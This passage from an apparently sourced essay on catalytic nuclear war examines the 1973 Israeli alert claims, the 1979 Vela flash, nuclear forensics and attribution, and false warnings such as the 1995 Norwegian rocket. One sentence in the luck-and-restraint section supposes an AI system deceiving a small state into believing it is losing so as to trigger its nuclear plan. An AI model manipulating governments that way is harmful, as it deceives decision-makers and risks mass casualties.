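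On the Israeli side, the most detailed account comes from Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to the minister Yisrael Galili. Azaryahu was waiting outside a war cabinet meeting on 7 October, and Galili told him afterwards that Dayan had asked Meir to let the head of the atomic energy commission start preparing a nuclear demonstration, to save time if Israel needed one later. Galili and the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, had objected strongly, and Meir had refused.

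Colby, Cohen and colleagues (2013) spent almost a year searching American archives and interviewing participants for *The Israeli “Nuclear Alert” of 1973*. They found no document recording an Israeli alert, and only Quandt remembered one. James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, recalled no such report, and Henry Kissinger rejected the story. The researchers still believed Quandt, because he had the right access and no obvious motive to invent anything. They concluded that Israel had probably taken some precautionary steps with its missiles, possibly on Dayan's own initiative, but that it had not tried to blackmail anyone.

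They also found no sign that the steps affected the airlift. The Americans decided on it several days after the report that Quandt remembers. Soviet supply flights to the Arab side, the Egyptian president's rejection of a ceasefire and domestic pressure on Nixon explain the decision well enough.

Raz (2014), in *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair*, doubts even the precautionary steps. On 17 October an American satellite found two brigades of Soviet Scud missiles in the Nile Delta. The Israeli chief of staff, David Elazar, responded by deploying a Jericho battery without camouflage. He assumed that Soviet satellites would see it and that Moscow would tell Cairo. Raz thinks Quandt is probably remembering this episode and dating it ten days too early. He adds that Quandt's accounts have varied over the years, and that there is no evidence Dayan acted behind Meir's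 back.

Raz's explanation is simpler because it accounts for the missing documents without supposing that someone lost or hid a report, but it isn't proven. Colby and colleagues knew about the deployment of 17 October and treated it as a separate event, and a quick check of the missiles when war broke out might have left few records. But both studies agree that Israel did not use an alert to obtain the airlift. Elazar ordered his deployment after the airlift had begun, and he meant it for the Soviets and Egyptians.

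This weakens one argument for the catalytic posture. Alexander Montgomery, the third reviewer in the discussion that McAllister and colleagues published, counted 1973 as a success because Israel got its supplies. If Israel sent no signal, or if nobody in Washington acted on one, the supplies are poor evidence that signalling works. Israel's nuclear weapons may still have mattered simply because they existed. Colby and colleagues think the weapons strengthened the American interest in preventing an Israeli defeat.

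### Pakistan in 1990

The evidence for the Pakistani case is weaker. An uprising in Kashmir had raised tension between India and Pakistan, and in May 1990 President George H. W. Bush sent his deputy national security adviser, Robert Gates, to both capitals. Three years later, Hersh wrote in *The New Yorker* that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing nuclear weapons and aircraft to carry them. If Pakistan meant the Americans to notice these preparations, the Gates mission looks like an example of a catalytic posture working.

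Many of the people involved doubted the story. At a meeting in Washington in 1994, former officials, including the American ambassadors to India and Pakistan during the crisis, said they knew of no credible evidence that Pakistan had deployed nuclear weapons. Fear that a conventional war might escalate would have been reason enough to send Gates.

By several accounts, Gates told Pakistan's leaders that they would lose a war with India and should not expect American help, and he pressed them to stop supporting militants in Kashmir. That October, Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, which under American law ended most aid and stopped deliveries of fighter aircraft. American military attachés in the region had seen little sign that India was about to invade, which weakens Montgomery's view that the posture was a political success because India did not invade.

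### Restraint, luck and the patron's answer

American officials understood how a small state might use their fear of nuclear weapons to put pressure on them. The CIA analysed South Africa's position in those terms, and Quandt saw the same possibility with Israel. But Washington could recognise the pressure without giving way to it. It sent a mediator to Pakistan and later imposed sanctions. South Africa's relations with Washington did improve under Reagan, but *Apartheid and Aggression* says this was because of the administration's anti-communism and had nothing to do with the bomb.

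These cases arguably show restraint. South Africa never sent its private message, Meir immediately turned Dayan down, and no patron ended up in a nuclear war. Colby and colleagues take mild reassurance from 1973, concluding that other governments won't necessarily see steps to protect or prepare nuclear weapons as escalation. Raz objects that the alert probably never happened, so it can't support that conclusion. He thinks the ministers rejected Dayan's proposal because they correctly expected a nuclear signal to worsen Israel's position.

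South Africa's restraint, however, applied only to the bomb itself. *Apartheid and Aggression* lists three major operations in Angola in the three years before the country had a usable device and fourteen in the three years after. It argues that nuclear weapons made South African leaders less afraid of provoking the Soviets. The weapons were at most one cause among several. Military spending had risen about sixfold during the 1970s, and the more hawkish P. W. Botha had replaced the cautious John Vorster as prime minister. Still, South Africa's nuclear plan for emergencies may have encouraged it to take risks that could cause one.

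Narang and Sagan (2022) write in *The Fragile Balance of Terror* that the newer nuclear states have avoided escalation "largely through luck". That claim is hard to test with so few cases, and it undervalues the judgment behind Meir's decision. But her judgment depended on a reasonably accurate picture of the war. Dayan thought Israel might be close to destruction when American officials did not. South Africa's second phase would have begun whenever its leaders believed that the military balance had turned against them. A third party, whether a rival government or an AI system, could therefore try to set such a plan in motion by convincing the small state that it was losing, without having to deceive the superpower.

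## The 1979 flash and the problem of naming who set off a bomb

The unexplained flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 is the closest thing to a real test of the second step, blame. It looked like a nuclear explosion, and no government admitted to causing it. The United States had excellent detection equipment, but its experts could not agree on whether a bomb had gone off, let alone whose it was. The flash did no known harm and led to no retaliation.

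### Two pulses of light

Vela 6911, the satellite that recorded the flash, was one of a series the United States launched to watch for nuclear tests above ground, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty had banned in 1963. It carried two light sensors called bhangmeters. At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September, both recorded a very short flash followed by a longer one, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere.

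*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) explains why a bomb flashes twice. Within a microsecond, the bomb's material becomes a plasma at about ten million degrees, and its X-rays heat the surrounding air into a fireball. The fireball brightens at first because it is growing, then dims as the effect of cooling overtakes that of growth. Meanwhile, the shock front, a shell of hot compressed air, hides the much hotter interior. When the shell cools enough to become transparent, light from inside escapes and the brightness rises again. The second pulse lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99% of the energy. Natural events might match the brightness or the timing, but not both.

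The timing also gives the bomb's yield, because larger explosions go through the same stages more slowly. Doubling the yield from one kiloton to two makes each stage take about 1.3 times as long. The 1979 signal dipped about 5 milliseconds after it began and peaked again at about 53 milliseconds, which suggests one or two kilotons, roughly a tenth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

The bhangmeters took no pictures, so they could not show where the flash was, as Sublette (2001) notes in *Report on the 1979 Vela Incident*. A member of the government's review panel later explained in the Wilson Center's *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019) that analysts arrived at "South Atlantic" by ruling out the areas that other satellites could see, since none of those satellites had reported the flash.

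### The Ruina panel

At first, most of the government scientists who saw the data thought the flash was a bomb. Burr and Cohen's collection of declassified documents, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (2016), shows that a CIA-sponsored panel reached that view in October. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM, wrote on 19 October that he would bet 2 to 1 on a nuclear explosion. Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, then appointed eight outside scientists, including Garwin, under Jack Ruina, an engineering professor at MIT. Press limited them to technical questions, mainly whether the signal could have had a natural cause or been a false alarm.

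The panel reported in May 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion", mainly because the readings from the satellite's two sensors didn't match as they should have. One sensor was more sensitive than the other, but if the first read 20 when the second read 10, the second should have read 10 again whenever the first returned to 20. The 1979 readings followed the pattern of twelve earlier explosions during the first pulse but departed from it during the second. Sensors 30 centimetres apart have practically the same view of a distant fireball but can have quite different views of something a few metres away. The panel therefore suspected that an object near the satellite had reflected sunlight into the sensors, perhaps debris knocked loose by a tiny meteoroid. The Vela satellites had already recorded about a hundred unexplained flashes, known as the "zoo", and the panel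 thought this was probably another.

One member said afterwards that the panel had begun by putting the odds at 4 to 1 in favour of a bomb and had ended at 4 to 1 against. That shift means treating the evidence it considered as sixteen times more likely if there was no bomb than if there was one. That is a lot to infer from a discrepancy in half the signal from an old satellite. But the panel did not claim to have ruled out an explosion, and Wolfgang Panofsky, another member, called its conclusion a "Scotch verdict", meaning not proven.

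Many people in the intelligence agencies rejected the report. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called it a "whitewash, due to political considerations". There were political reasons to prefer a meteoroid as the explanation. Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months before the flash, and a finding that Israel had tested a bomb would have raised the question of sanctions. In February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test. None of this shows that the panel was dishonest. Garwin changed his mind while serving on it, and Burr and Cohen could not find out why.

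### What the later analyses added

Wright is a physical scientist at UNSW Canberra in Australia, and De Geer worked for Sweden's defence research agency. Their 2017 paper notes that a memory fault made Vela 6911 lose the second half of every recording from July 1972 to March 1978. The panel therefore had no recent full recording of a known explosion from both of the satellite's sensors to use in its comparison, and its report did not mention this.

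They offer another cause for the mismatch. Once a flash triggered the bhangmeters, the electronics stopped subtracting background light, and sunlight reflected from the Earth began to affect the reading as the satellite turned. This effect usually began about 100 milliseconds after the trigger, and the panel had cut off its twelve comparison signals at 100 milliseconds. But in tests after September 1979, the effect sometimes began within 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. It could therefore have distorted the second pulse of a real explosion.

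Their case against the meteoroid is partly geometrical. Only an impact on one of the six solar panels next to the sensors, out of 24 panels in all, could have sent debris into the sensors' view quickly, and most of that debris would have flown away from them. In a 1980 study, one contractor had already called a single reflecting particle "conceivable, but so improbable as to stress reason".

One of Wright and De Geer's statistical arguments is weaker than it looks. Of 83 zoo events, 39 were dim enough to compare with the 1979 flash and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. If the two properties are independent, the chance that a zoo event has both is (39/83) × (3/83), or about 0.017. That is about one event in 59, not the one in 5,000 that Wright and De Geer give. At the rate the satellites recorded zoo events, each sensor would record such an event about once every 16 years, which is not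 rare enough to be remarkable. Their better argument is that no zoo event had a first pulse like a bomb's with both sensors in agreement.

Two other kinds of evidence came from far away. Three underwater microphones near Ascension Island, part of a system for locating missile splashdowns, had picked up a strong pulse at 02:43. The Naval Research Laboratory put 75 people to work on it and estimated that the sound had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. Sound in the deep ocean covers about 1.5 kilometres a second, so the journey would have taken

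10,000 / 1.5 ≈ 6,670 seconds, or 111 minutes,

which puts the source at about 00:52, within a minute or so of the flash. The match depends on the distance, since an error of 500 kilometres would move the time by more than five minutes. The laboratory thought the sound came from near the Prince Edward Islands, a South African possession about 2,200 kilometres south-east of Cape Town, and had bounced off an underwater slope on the way.

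The panel and the laboratory described the sound very differently. The panel reported weak signals, only a few decibels above the noise, and counted 176 signals above background in 156 hours. With more than one signal an hour, finding one at about the right time would mean very little. Alan Berman, the laboratory's research director, insisted that the pulse was 25 decibels above the noise, or about 300 times as powerful as the noise. His staff had searched the 30 days on either side and found nothing else like it. In a second paper, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, De Geer and Wright (2018) suggest that the panel might have used a noisier station in Newfoundland, or a weaker signal that reached Ascension by the direct route. The laboratory's full report was still classified when they wrote, so outsiders could not check.

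The other evidence came from the thyroid glands of sheep. Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor in Memphis, had for years been testing glands from a Melbourne slaughterhouse for iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission that grazing animals concentrate in the thyroid. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about 1% of any iodine from 22 September would have remained when he measured the first suspicious sample on 12 November. He saw nothing at first, but after measuring the samples again the following February, he decided that the iodine had been there and had since decayed. Three specialists initially put the signal at six, five and one standard deviations above the background, and in 1981 they agreed on 3.1. Random noise would produce a signal that strong only about once in a thousand measurements. Weather data showed that air from the Prince Edward Islands could have reached south-eastern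 Australia by 26 September, when it rained on the pastures.

Air sampling flights found no fallout, and a report of fallout in New Zealand rain was a false alarm. De Geer and Wright reply that a storm near the islands would have washed most of the fallout into the sea, and that the rest was too thin for the aircraft to detect. That is plausible, but it only explains why evidence is missing. They call the combined data "a strong indicator for a nuclear explosion", which seems about right. The iodine alone would not convince many people, and most of the acoustic evidence is secret, but it would be quite a coincidence if each had an unrelated cause.

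### Whose bomb?

If the flash was a bomb, the instruments could not show whose it was. American analysts considered Israel, South Africa, the two together, India, Pakistan and even the Soviet Union. South Africa was the obvious suspect because of its location and its Kalahari test site, but American nuclear specialists doubted that it could have built such a low-yield device. Israel had the expertise to build one. In February 1980, CBS News reported that Israel had carried out a test, citing a book that Israeli censors had banned, and the Israeli defence minister had the reporter's press credentials withdrawn. Burr and Cohen think an Israeli test, possibly with South African help, is the most likely explanation, but they know of nothing that ties the flash to any state. The United States has never officially named anyone, and *The Vela Incident* (Hanks 2026) still treats whether a test took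 place as an open question.

The 1979 flash is only limited evidence that a catalyst could avoid being identified. If the flash was a bomb, it was a tiny one, set off in a storm in one of the emptiest places on Earth. A bomb in a city would leave tons of debris and no doubt that it had gone off. Washington also had good reasons not to find a culprit in 1979, whereas a government that had just lost a city would be under enormous pressure to find one quickly.

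### How nuclear forensics works

Nuclear forensics analyses physical evidence to trace nuclear material or an explosion to its source. It helps with attribution, the judgment about who was responsible, but is not enough on its own. The National Academies' *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence* (2021), requested by Congress, makes the same distinction. After an explosion, the work goes roughly as follows, with approximate times that assume aircraft and laboratories are ready.

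1. Satellites, seismometers and other sensors give the time, place and approximate yield within minutes or hours.
2. Aircraft fly through the cloud with filters, and teams on the ground collect dust and melted glass. The first useful samples probably reach a laboratory in a day or two.
3. Technicians measure gamma rays from the samples, which can show within hours whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. They then dissolve the samples, separate the elements chemically and count the isotopes in a mass spectrometer, which takes days.
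4. Weapon designers work backwards from the isotopes to the original fuel and the type of device. The ratio of fission products to unburnt fuel shows how efficient the bomb was, and a sophisticated design narrows the list of makers. A first answer may take a week, and a detailed reconstruction may take several weeks or months.
5. Analysts compare the results with records and samples from known reactors, enrichment plants and weapons. This is quick if they hold a matching sample and may never succeed if they don't.
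6. Intelligence agencies and police combine all this with intercepted messages, shipping records, informants and arrests. They start on the first day and have no fixed date for finishing.

Laboratories are faster with intact material, such as plutonium that police seize from a smuggler. The International Technical Working Group, a network of forensic specialists, runs exercises in which laboratories report after 24 hours, one week and two months.

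### Dating a piece of plutonium

One standard measurement tells analysts when somebody last purified a batch of plutonium. Weapons plutonium always contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount of americium in the metal shows how long ago that was. After t years, the ratio of americium-241 atoms to remaining plutonium-241 atoms is

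R = 2^(t/14.3) − 1.

Solving for the age gives

t = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R).

If a laboratory measures R = 0.62, then t = 14.3 × log₂(1.62), which is about 10 years. Analysts can then rule out any country that they are sure was not separating plutonium at that time.

The formula assumes that the purification was perfect, that nothing has since added or removed either element, and that no americium has decayed. The last assumption is harmless over a decade, because americium-241 has a half-life of more than 430 years. Imperfect purification matters more. If the chemists had left behind one americium atom for every twenty of plutonium-241, a ratio of 0.62 would mean an age of about nine years. Melting an old batch together with a new one would also give a misleading date, somewhere between the dates of the two batches. Laboratories check for such problems by measuring other pairs of isotopes, which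 should all give the same age.

Debris is much harder to date because the explosion changes the amounts of plutonium and americium. Its neutrons split some of the plutonium-241, make more of it from plutonium-240, and turn some of the americium into other isotopes. Americium and plutonium also condense at different temperatures as the fireball cools, so a grain of debris may hold them in a different ratio from the bomb. The grain also contains soil and concrete, and sometimes plutonium from the atmospheric tests of the 1950s and 1960s. Analysts have to measure many grains and calculate what the fuel contained before the explosion, and the resulting date will be less certain.

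### Whether the laboratories are ready

A joint working group of the American Physical Society and the American Association for the Advancement of Science prepared an unclassified report on nuclear forensics for Congress in 2008. The American Physical Society's *Nuclear Forensics*, an article about that work, argues for realistic exercises that include the leaders who would have to decide whom to blame. Without such exercises, a president might have to learn to interpret a preliminary isotope result during a nuclear crisis.

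In 2010 the National Academies published *Nuclear Forensics: A Capability at Risk*. At the time, the American programme relied almost entirely on staff and leftover money from other programmes. In 2021 the Academies were still recommending changes to policy, operations and research. That January, a presidential memorandum gave the leading role to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American warheads. The agency has the weapon designers and many of the reference samples, but this also means that much of the evidence behind any American accusation would be secret.

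International detection has improved a great deal since 1979. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation has built about nine-tenths of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories. Any one of several types of sensor might now settle whether another flash like Vela's was a nuclear explosion, although De Geer and Wright wrote in 2018 that coverage of the southern Indian Ocean was still worse than elsewhere. The network can show that a bomb went off and roughly where, but it has no mandate to name a culprit. No international body holds samples of every country's weapons material, because countries treat the composition of their weapons as secret.

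A government that wanted to persuade sceptical foreigners would therefore have to publish information it normally protects or ask them to trust it, and in 1979 the American government could not persuade even its own intelligence agencies.

### The case that an attacker would be caught

Kahn's scenario, in which missiles from unidentified submarines destroy cities, depends on the attacker staying anonymous. In *The Sham of All Fears*, an essay summarising their article in *International Security*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013) argue that staying anonymous is much harder than people suppose. They asked whether a hostile state might give terrorists a nuclear weapon in order to attack without being blamed. They think it would not, because victims would probably trace the attack first to the group and then to its sponsor.

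Lieber and Press examined a decade of terrorist incidents to see how often attacks were traced to the groups responsible. According to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, a policy brief on their work, investigators had traced 73% of high-casualty attacks. For attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major ally, Lieber and Press put the figure at 97%. A nuclear attack would get far more investigators than any of these attacks did.

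Tracing a terrorist group to its sponsor relies on elimination, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. Only Pakistan, in their judgment, both sponsored terrorism and had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them.

They also doubt that a victim would hold back for lack of proof. In their hypothetical case, Hezbollah bombs Israel and Israel suspects that Iran supplied the weapon. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes them asking whether "lingering doubts about sponsorship" would stop Israel from retaliating harshly against Tehran. A state thinking of supplying terrorists would have to assume that such doubts would not prevent retaliation.

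This is a strong argument against the plot it addresses, because a government that hands a bomb to a group it is known to support could hardly expect to escape suspicion. But parts of the argument make catalytic war look more feasible. If Israel would strike Tehran despite its doubts, a third party that wanted a war between them would only need to create the suspicion. A short list of sponsors would also help anyone looking for a country to frame. Lieber and Press were asking whether a guilty state could expect to escape, and their answer doesn't show that an innocent state could expect to be spared.

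The 97% also comes from attackers who mostly did not mind being known. Terrorist groups often claim their attacks because they want credit, and the groups that stay silent usually don't try to steer the blame. A catalyst would work hard to make investigators blame someone else. The figure includes cases that investigators solved slowly, so we can infer little from it about what a government would know on the second day.

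Other critics questioned how much policy should rest on attribution. Six years before the article appeared, *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) had warned against a deterrence doctrine that relied strongly on forensics to support retaliation, because it was uncertain whether an anonymous attack could be deterred. The American government was moving towards such a doctrine anyway. Its 2018 strategy for countering terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, quoted in The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics*, said that deterring sponsors requires the means to attribute their support "quickly and accurately". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) found Lieber and Press's argument only partly reassuring, because even if no government ever hands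 over a bomb, a group might steal one or the material to build it.

Theft is a serious problem for attribution because correct forensics could then lead to the wrong country. Suppose investigators think there is a 60% chance that country A was behind an attack, and the debris then matches A's plutonium. If A was guilty, a match was certain. If somebody else was guilty and had taken material from wherever they could get it, perhaps one time in ten it would have been A's. The match then raises the chance of A's guilt to

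0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 94%.

Suppose instead that the somebody else wanted to frame A and had an even chance of getting hold of A's plutonium. The same match then raises the chance that A was responsible only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 75%. The laboratory would report the same result in both cases. How strongly the match implicates A depends on whether anyone else had the motive and the means to plant the plutonium, which is a question for intelligence agencies. Weapons plutonium is extremely difficult to steal, and that probably protects against such a plot better than anything done after the explosion.

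### How a terrorist bomb could draw in the major powers

In *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack* (2010), Robert Ayson, a strategic studies scholar in New Zealand, asked whether a single terrorist bomb could cause a far worse catastrophe, a nuclear exchange between major powers. He thought this unlikely, and admitted that it takes some imagination to see how Russia or China would come under suspicion after an attack on the United States. But he found several ways it might happen.

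The Americans might trace the material to Russian stocks, and Russia might deny having lost any. Or the Americans might refuse to believe that a terrorist group could have carried out the attack alone. They would then consider each nuclear state in turn, and Ayson wondered when, in this "nuclear Cluedo", they would definitely rule out Russia and China. If the attack came during a confrontation with one of those countries, after both sides had made threats, officials might well assume that country was involved.

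Ayson's other routes don't require anyone to blame a major power. A president would probably put American forces, including nuclear forces, on higher alert within hours, and Moscow or Beijing might take this as preparation for an attack. Or the United States might strike the terrorists and their supposed sponsors close to Russian or Chinese territory. In either case, the United States could be right about who planted the bomb and still end up at war with a country that had nothing to do with it. Better forensics would not help much here, but the messages that the 1971 and 1973 agreements provide for might help, at least between Washington and Moscow.

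The terrorists in these scenarios may not have intended a wider war, so not all of them would be catalysts in the strict sense. But a group that did intend one could choose when to attack. *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018), a Nautilus Institute paper that directly addresses catalytic war, concludes that a determined non-state group could, with difficulty, become capable of a nuclear attack. Fear of revenge might not deter such a group.

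### Hours and weeks

The danger is greatest in the first few days. Within hours of an explosion in a city, a government would have to decide whether to raise its alert level, what to tell the public and whether to expect a second bomb. By then it might have an estimate of the yield and a first guess at the fuel, but it would almost certainly not have a reconstruction of the device or a reliable match to a particular country's material. The first day's intelligence reports would be full of rumours and errors.

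The anthrax letters of 2001 show how slow scientific attribution can be, even with plenty of money and samples. The letters killed five people in the United States soon after the attacks of 11 September, and some officials and commentators quickly suspected Iraq. The FBI eventually traced the spores to an American army laboratory and in 2008 named one of its scientists, Bruce Ivins, as the culprit. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the science alone could not prove where the spores had come from. Analysis of nuclear debris should produce results much sooner, but the early suspicion of Iraq shows how people can suspect a government's existing enemies before the laboratory results arrive.

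A state has no technical reason to retaliate before it has identified the attacker. Unlike a large missile attack, a single bomb would leave most American or Russian nuclear forces untouched, so either country could retaliate just as effectively a month later. After 11 September, the United States waited nearly four weeks before it bombed Afghanistan, although it had named al-Qaeda within days.

India and Pakistan would have more trouble waiting, since their arsenals are smaller and missiles could cross between them in minutes. If a bomb of unknown origin went off in an Indian city during a crisis, Pakistan would have to guess whether India would wait for the evidence, and India would know that Pakistan was guessing. Both might then have reasons to act within a day, when laboratories would have barely started analyzing the first samples.

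## The Norwegian rocket of 1995 and other harmless events read as attacks

A government that has lost a city can wait days for a laboratory to analyse the debris, but if its radars show an approaching missile, it may have only ten minutes and no debris to analyse. On 25 January 1995, Russian officers had about ten minutes to identify a rocket rising off the coast of Norway, which turned out to be a research rocket that nobody had meant to alarm them with.

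### Why it looked like a Trident

Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII, from the island of Andøya before dawn to study the northern lights. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but none this big. The last stage burned out after 93 seconds. The rocket then coasted almost straight up to about 1,450 kilometres and came down near Spitsbergen 24 minutes after launch.

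The Russian radars could measure an object's position and speed but not its size. This caused trouble because, as David Wright (2015) explained in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, the radars could see only the rocket's third and fourth stages, whose speeds and positions closely matched those expected of the first two stages of a Trident, the American submarine-launched missile. The rocket also dropped its nose cone at about the height and speed at which a Trident would. A computer compared the readings with its stored examples and identified the rocket as a Trident.

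The rocket's path was a second coincidence. A warhead on that path could have reached a good position for a high-altitude nuclear explosion, which would have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack. Soviet planners had long worried about such an opening move, so a single missile looked less absurd than it otherwise might have.

### The letter from Oslo

The Norwegian foreign ministry had written to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. The letter gave a launch window of nearly four weeks, because the scientists had to wait for the right conditions. It listed the areas where the stages would fall, so ships could avoid them. It mentioned that the Black Brant had four stages, but not that it was larger than anything Norway had launched before. The ministry told the embassies they need not reply, so the Norwegians could not know whether the warning had reached the right people.

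Norway's letter announcing the launch had not reached the Russian radar crews, and accounts differ on why. An anonymous Russian general blamed foreign ministry officials who took the letter's reference to shipping literally and told sailors but not the military. The military may instead have received the letter and filed it as notice of another routine launch. The London research institute Chatham House points out that the 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow on announcing missile launches did not cover scientific launches.

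### The alarm and the briefcase

The most detailed account of the alarm is by David Hoffman of The Washington Post, whose article appears in the Congressional Record's *NATO Expansion* (1998). Nikolai Devyanin, the chief designer of Russia's nuclear briefcase, told him that the radar operators were under crushing pressure. They risked a reprimand for a false alarm, but they also remembered the uproar in 1987, when a young German, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed in Red Square. A missile could have hit the submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula in five or six minutes. The operators reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination, and the general on duty passed the alert up rather than risk the blame for a disaster.

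According to Devyanin, the alert then activated three briefcases, held by President Boris Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The three men spoke by telephone and followed the rocket on their terminals. A briefcase can only transmit permission to fire, and the General Staff controls the launch.

The published timings are approximate. A Trident from the Barents Sea could have reached the Russian mainland in ten minutes, according to PBS Frontline's *a close call*. Hoffman estimated that a Russian president would have about eight minutes to decide, while EUCOM, the US military's European Command, put it at ten minutes from detection. By one account, the Russians tracked the rocket for eight minutes before they could tell that it was heading out to sea. Wright says it took them about ten minutes. They therefore had little or no time left for a decision when they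 learned where it was going.

After the flight, a Russian media report alleging that the military had shot down a missile shocked the Norwegian authorities, according to the Oslo Nuclear Project. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the news briefly jolted currency markets. Hours after the report had proved false, unnamed Russian defence officials were still saying it was "too soon to tell" whether the launch had been a test of their radars.

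### How close Russia came

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" because, he argued, no leader had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat. In 2013 the arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione wrote that he believed senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. Blair (1997) used the incident as the start of a fictional minute-by-minute scenario in which the Russian president does order a launch. According to EUCOM's history, Russian submarine commanders also received orders to prepare for retaliation. But the history dates the first news reports to a week after the event, although Yeltsin had talked about it publicly the next day, so its details need some caution.

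Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, thinks the alarm probably got no higher than the command centre of the early-warning troops. In an interview for Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), he rated the incident "3 out of 10" for seriousness and found it quite plausible that someone had staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day. He also said that Russia's system is not designed to launch anything in response to one missile, and that the standard practice is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

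Yeltsin's statement that he had used the briefcase is the best evidence that the alarm reached him, but he had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya was damaging Russia's military reputation, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of the country's nuclear weapons. The early-warning troops also had a reason to exaggerate, because another branch of the armed forces was trying to take over part of their system. Russian officials who dismissed the affair were hardly neutral either.

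Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, gave an account somewhere between the two. He wrote that the system activated automatically all the way up to the briefcase, that officers sorted the matter out within minutes, and that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. This fits fairly well with what James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress in 1996, when he described "some sort of" alert, short of a full strategic one. We may never know when Yeltsin first saw the briefcase light up. But even if he saw it within minutes, alerting the president falls far short of deciding to launch, and there is no good evidence that anyone came close to that decision.

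### The Moon, a relay station and the Sun

Other outside events had misled warning systems before. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. As Wright explained in *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015), the radar had picked up the rising Moon. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to travel to the Moon and back, compared with a few hundredths of a second for a missile a few thousand kilometres away. The designers had not thought to exclude such late echoes, so the 99.9% figure did not account for them.

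Accounts of the response range from calm checking to near panic. In the best-known version, a Canadian air marshal, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, which made an attack on the United States that day very unlikely. Engineers fixed the radar within weeks.

On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska lost its lines to both the air defence command and the Thule radar. Officers believed the lines followed separate routes, so losing them all at once looked like the start of an attack, and bomber crews rushed to their aircraft. The lines actually all ran through one commercial relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. The crew of a B-52 already flying near Thule confirmed by radio that nobody had attacked the base.

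The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 happened in a much worse political climate. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Early that morning, a satellite system reported first one American missile and then four more. According to Chatham House, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, checked other satellites in the same network and found that they agreed. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him more suspicious because he did not think the system warranted that much confidence. Radar showed nothing, and he doubted that the Americans would start a war with five missiles from one base. He reported a false alarm, though he later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. The satellites had probably mistaken reflected sunlight for missile launches.

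### Why the alarms stopped

In each of these cases, people had to interpret a sensor reading, or a sudden loss of readings, in light of what they already believed about the enemy. They had a deadline, and they looked for something to check the reading against.

If a radar gives a warning that is 100 times more likely when an attack is under way than when it isn't, the earlier estimates of an imminent attack rise from 1% to about 50% in a quiet year and from 20% to about 96% in a bad crisis. Only the crisis estimate exceeds the 60% threshold for striking first.

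The estimates fall to about 5% and 56% if a second sensor shows nothing, assuming it would miss only one real attack in twenty and never gives false alarms. The crisis figure is then just under the threshold.

Comparing two sensors works only if they can't fail for the same reason. Petrov's satellites agreed with one another, but they shared a weakness. The officers of 1961 wrongly thought they had separate communication lines. On 9 November 1979, an American training tape simulating a Soviet attack got into the computers that processed radar data. The warning reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, who was about to call the president when he learned that it was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Officers at Strategic Air Command had checked the data from the warning satellites, which the tape had not affected. Podvig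 (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, thought it quite possible that they would have decided to retaliate if the tape had fed false data into both channels.

In 1995 the second sensor could help only indirectly. Russian satellites were working properly, but they were watching the American land-based missile fields and could not see missiles launched from the sea, such as the supposed Trident. They could still show that no large attack was following it, and without one there was little point in blinding Russia's radars. More simply, the crews could keep tracking the rocket until they saw where it was going.

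Geography makes the deadline much tighter for Russia. Podvig calculated that in most scenarios the United States would have confirmation from both satellites and radars 20 to 25 minutes before the first missile landed. Russia might have it only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10. He argues that Soviet planners accepted that they could not depend on such short warning in peacetime, and intended to raise readiness during a crisis. If he is right, the Russian system is strongly biased against launching in peacetime, which supports his low rating for 1995. It also means the same rocket would have been more dangerous in a crisis, when Russia might have been ready to launch on warning.

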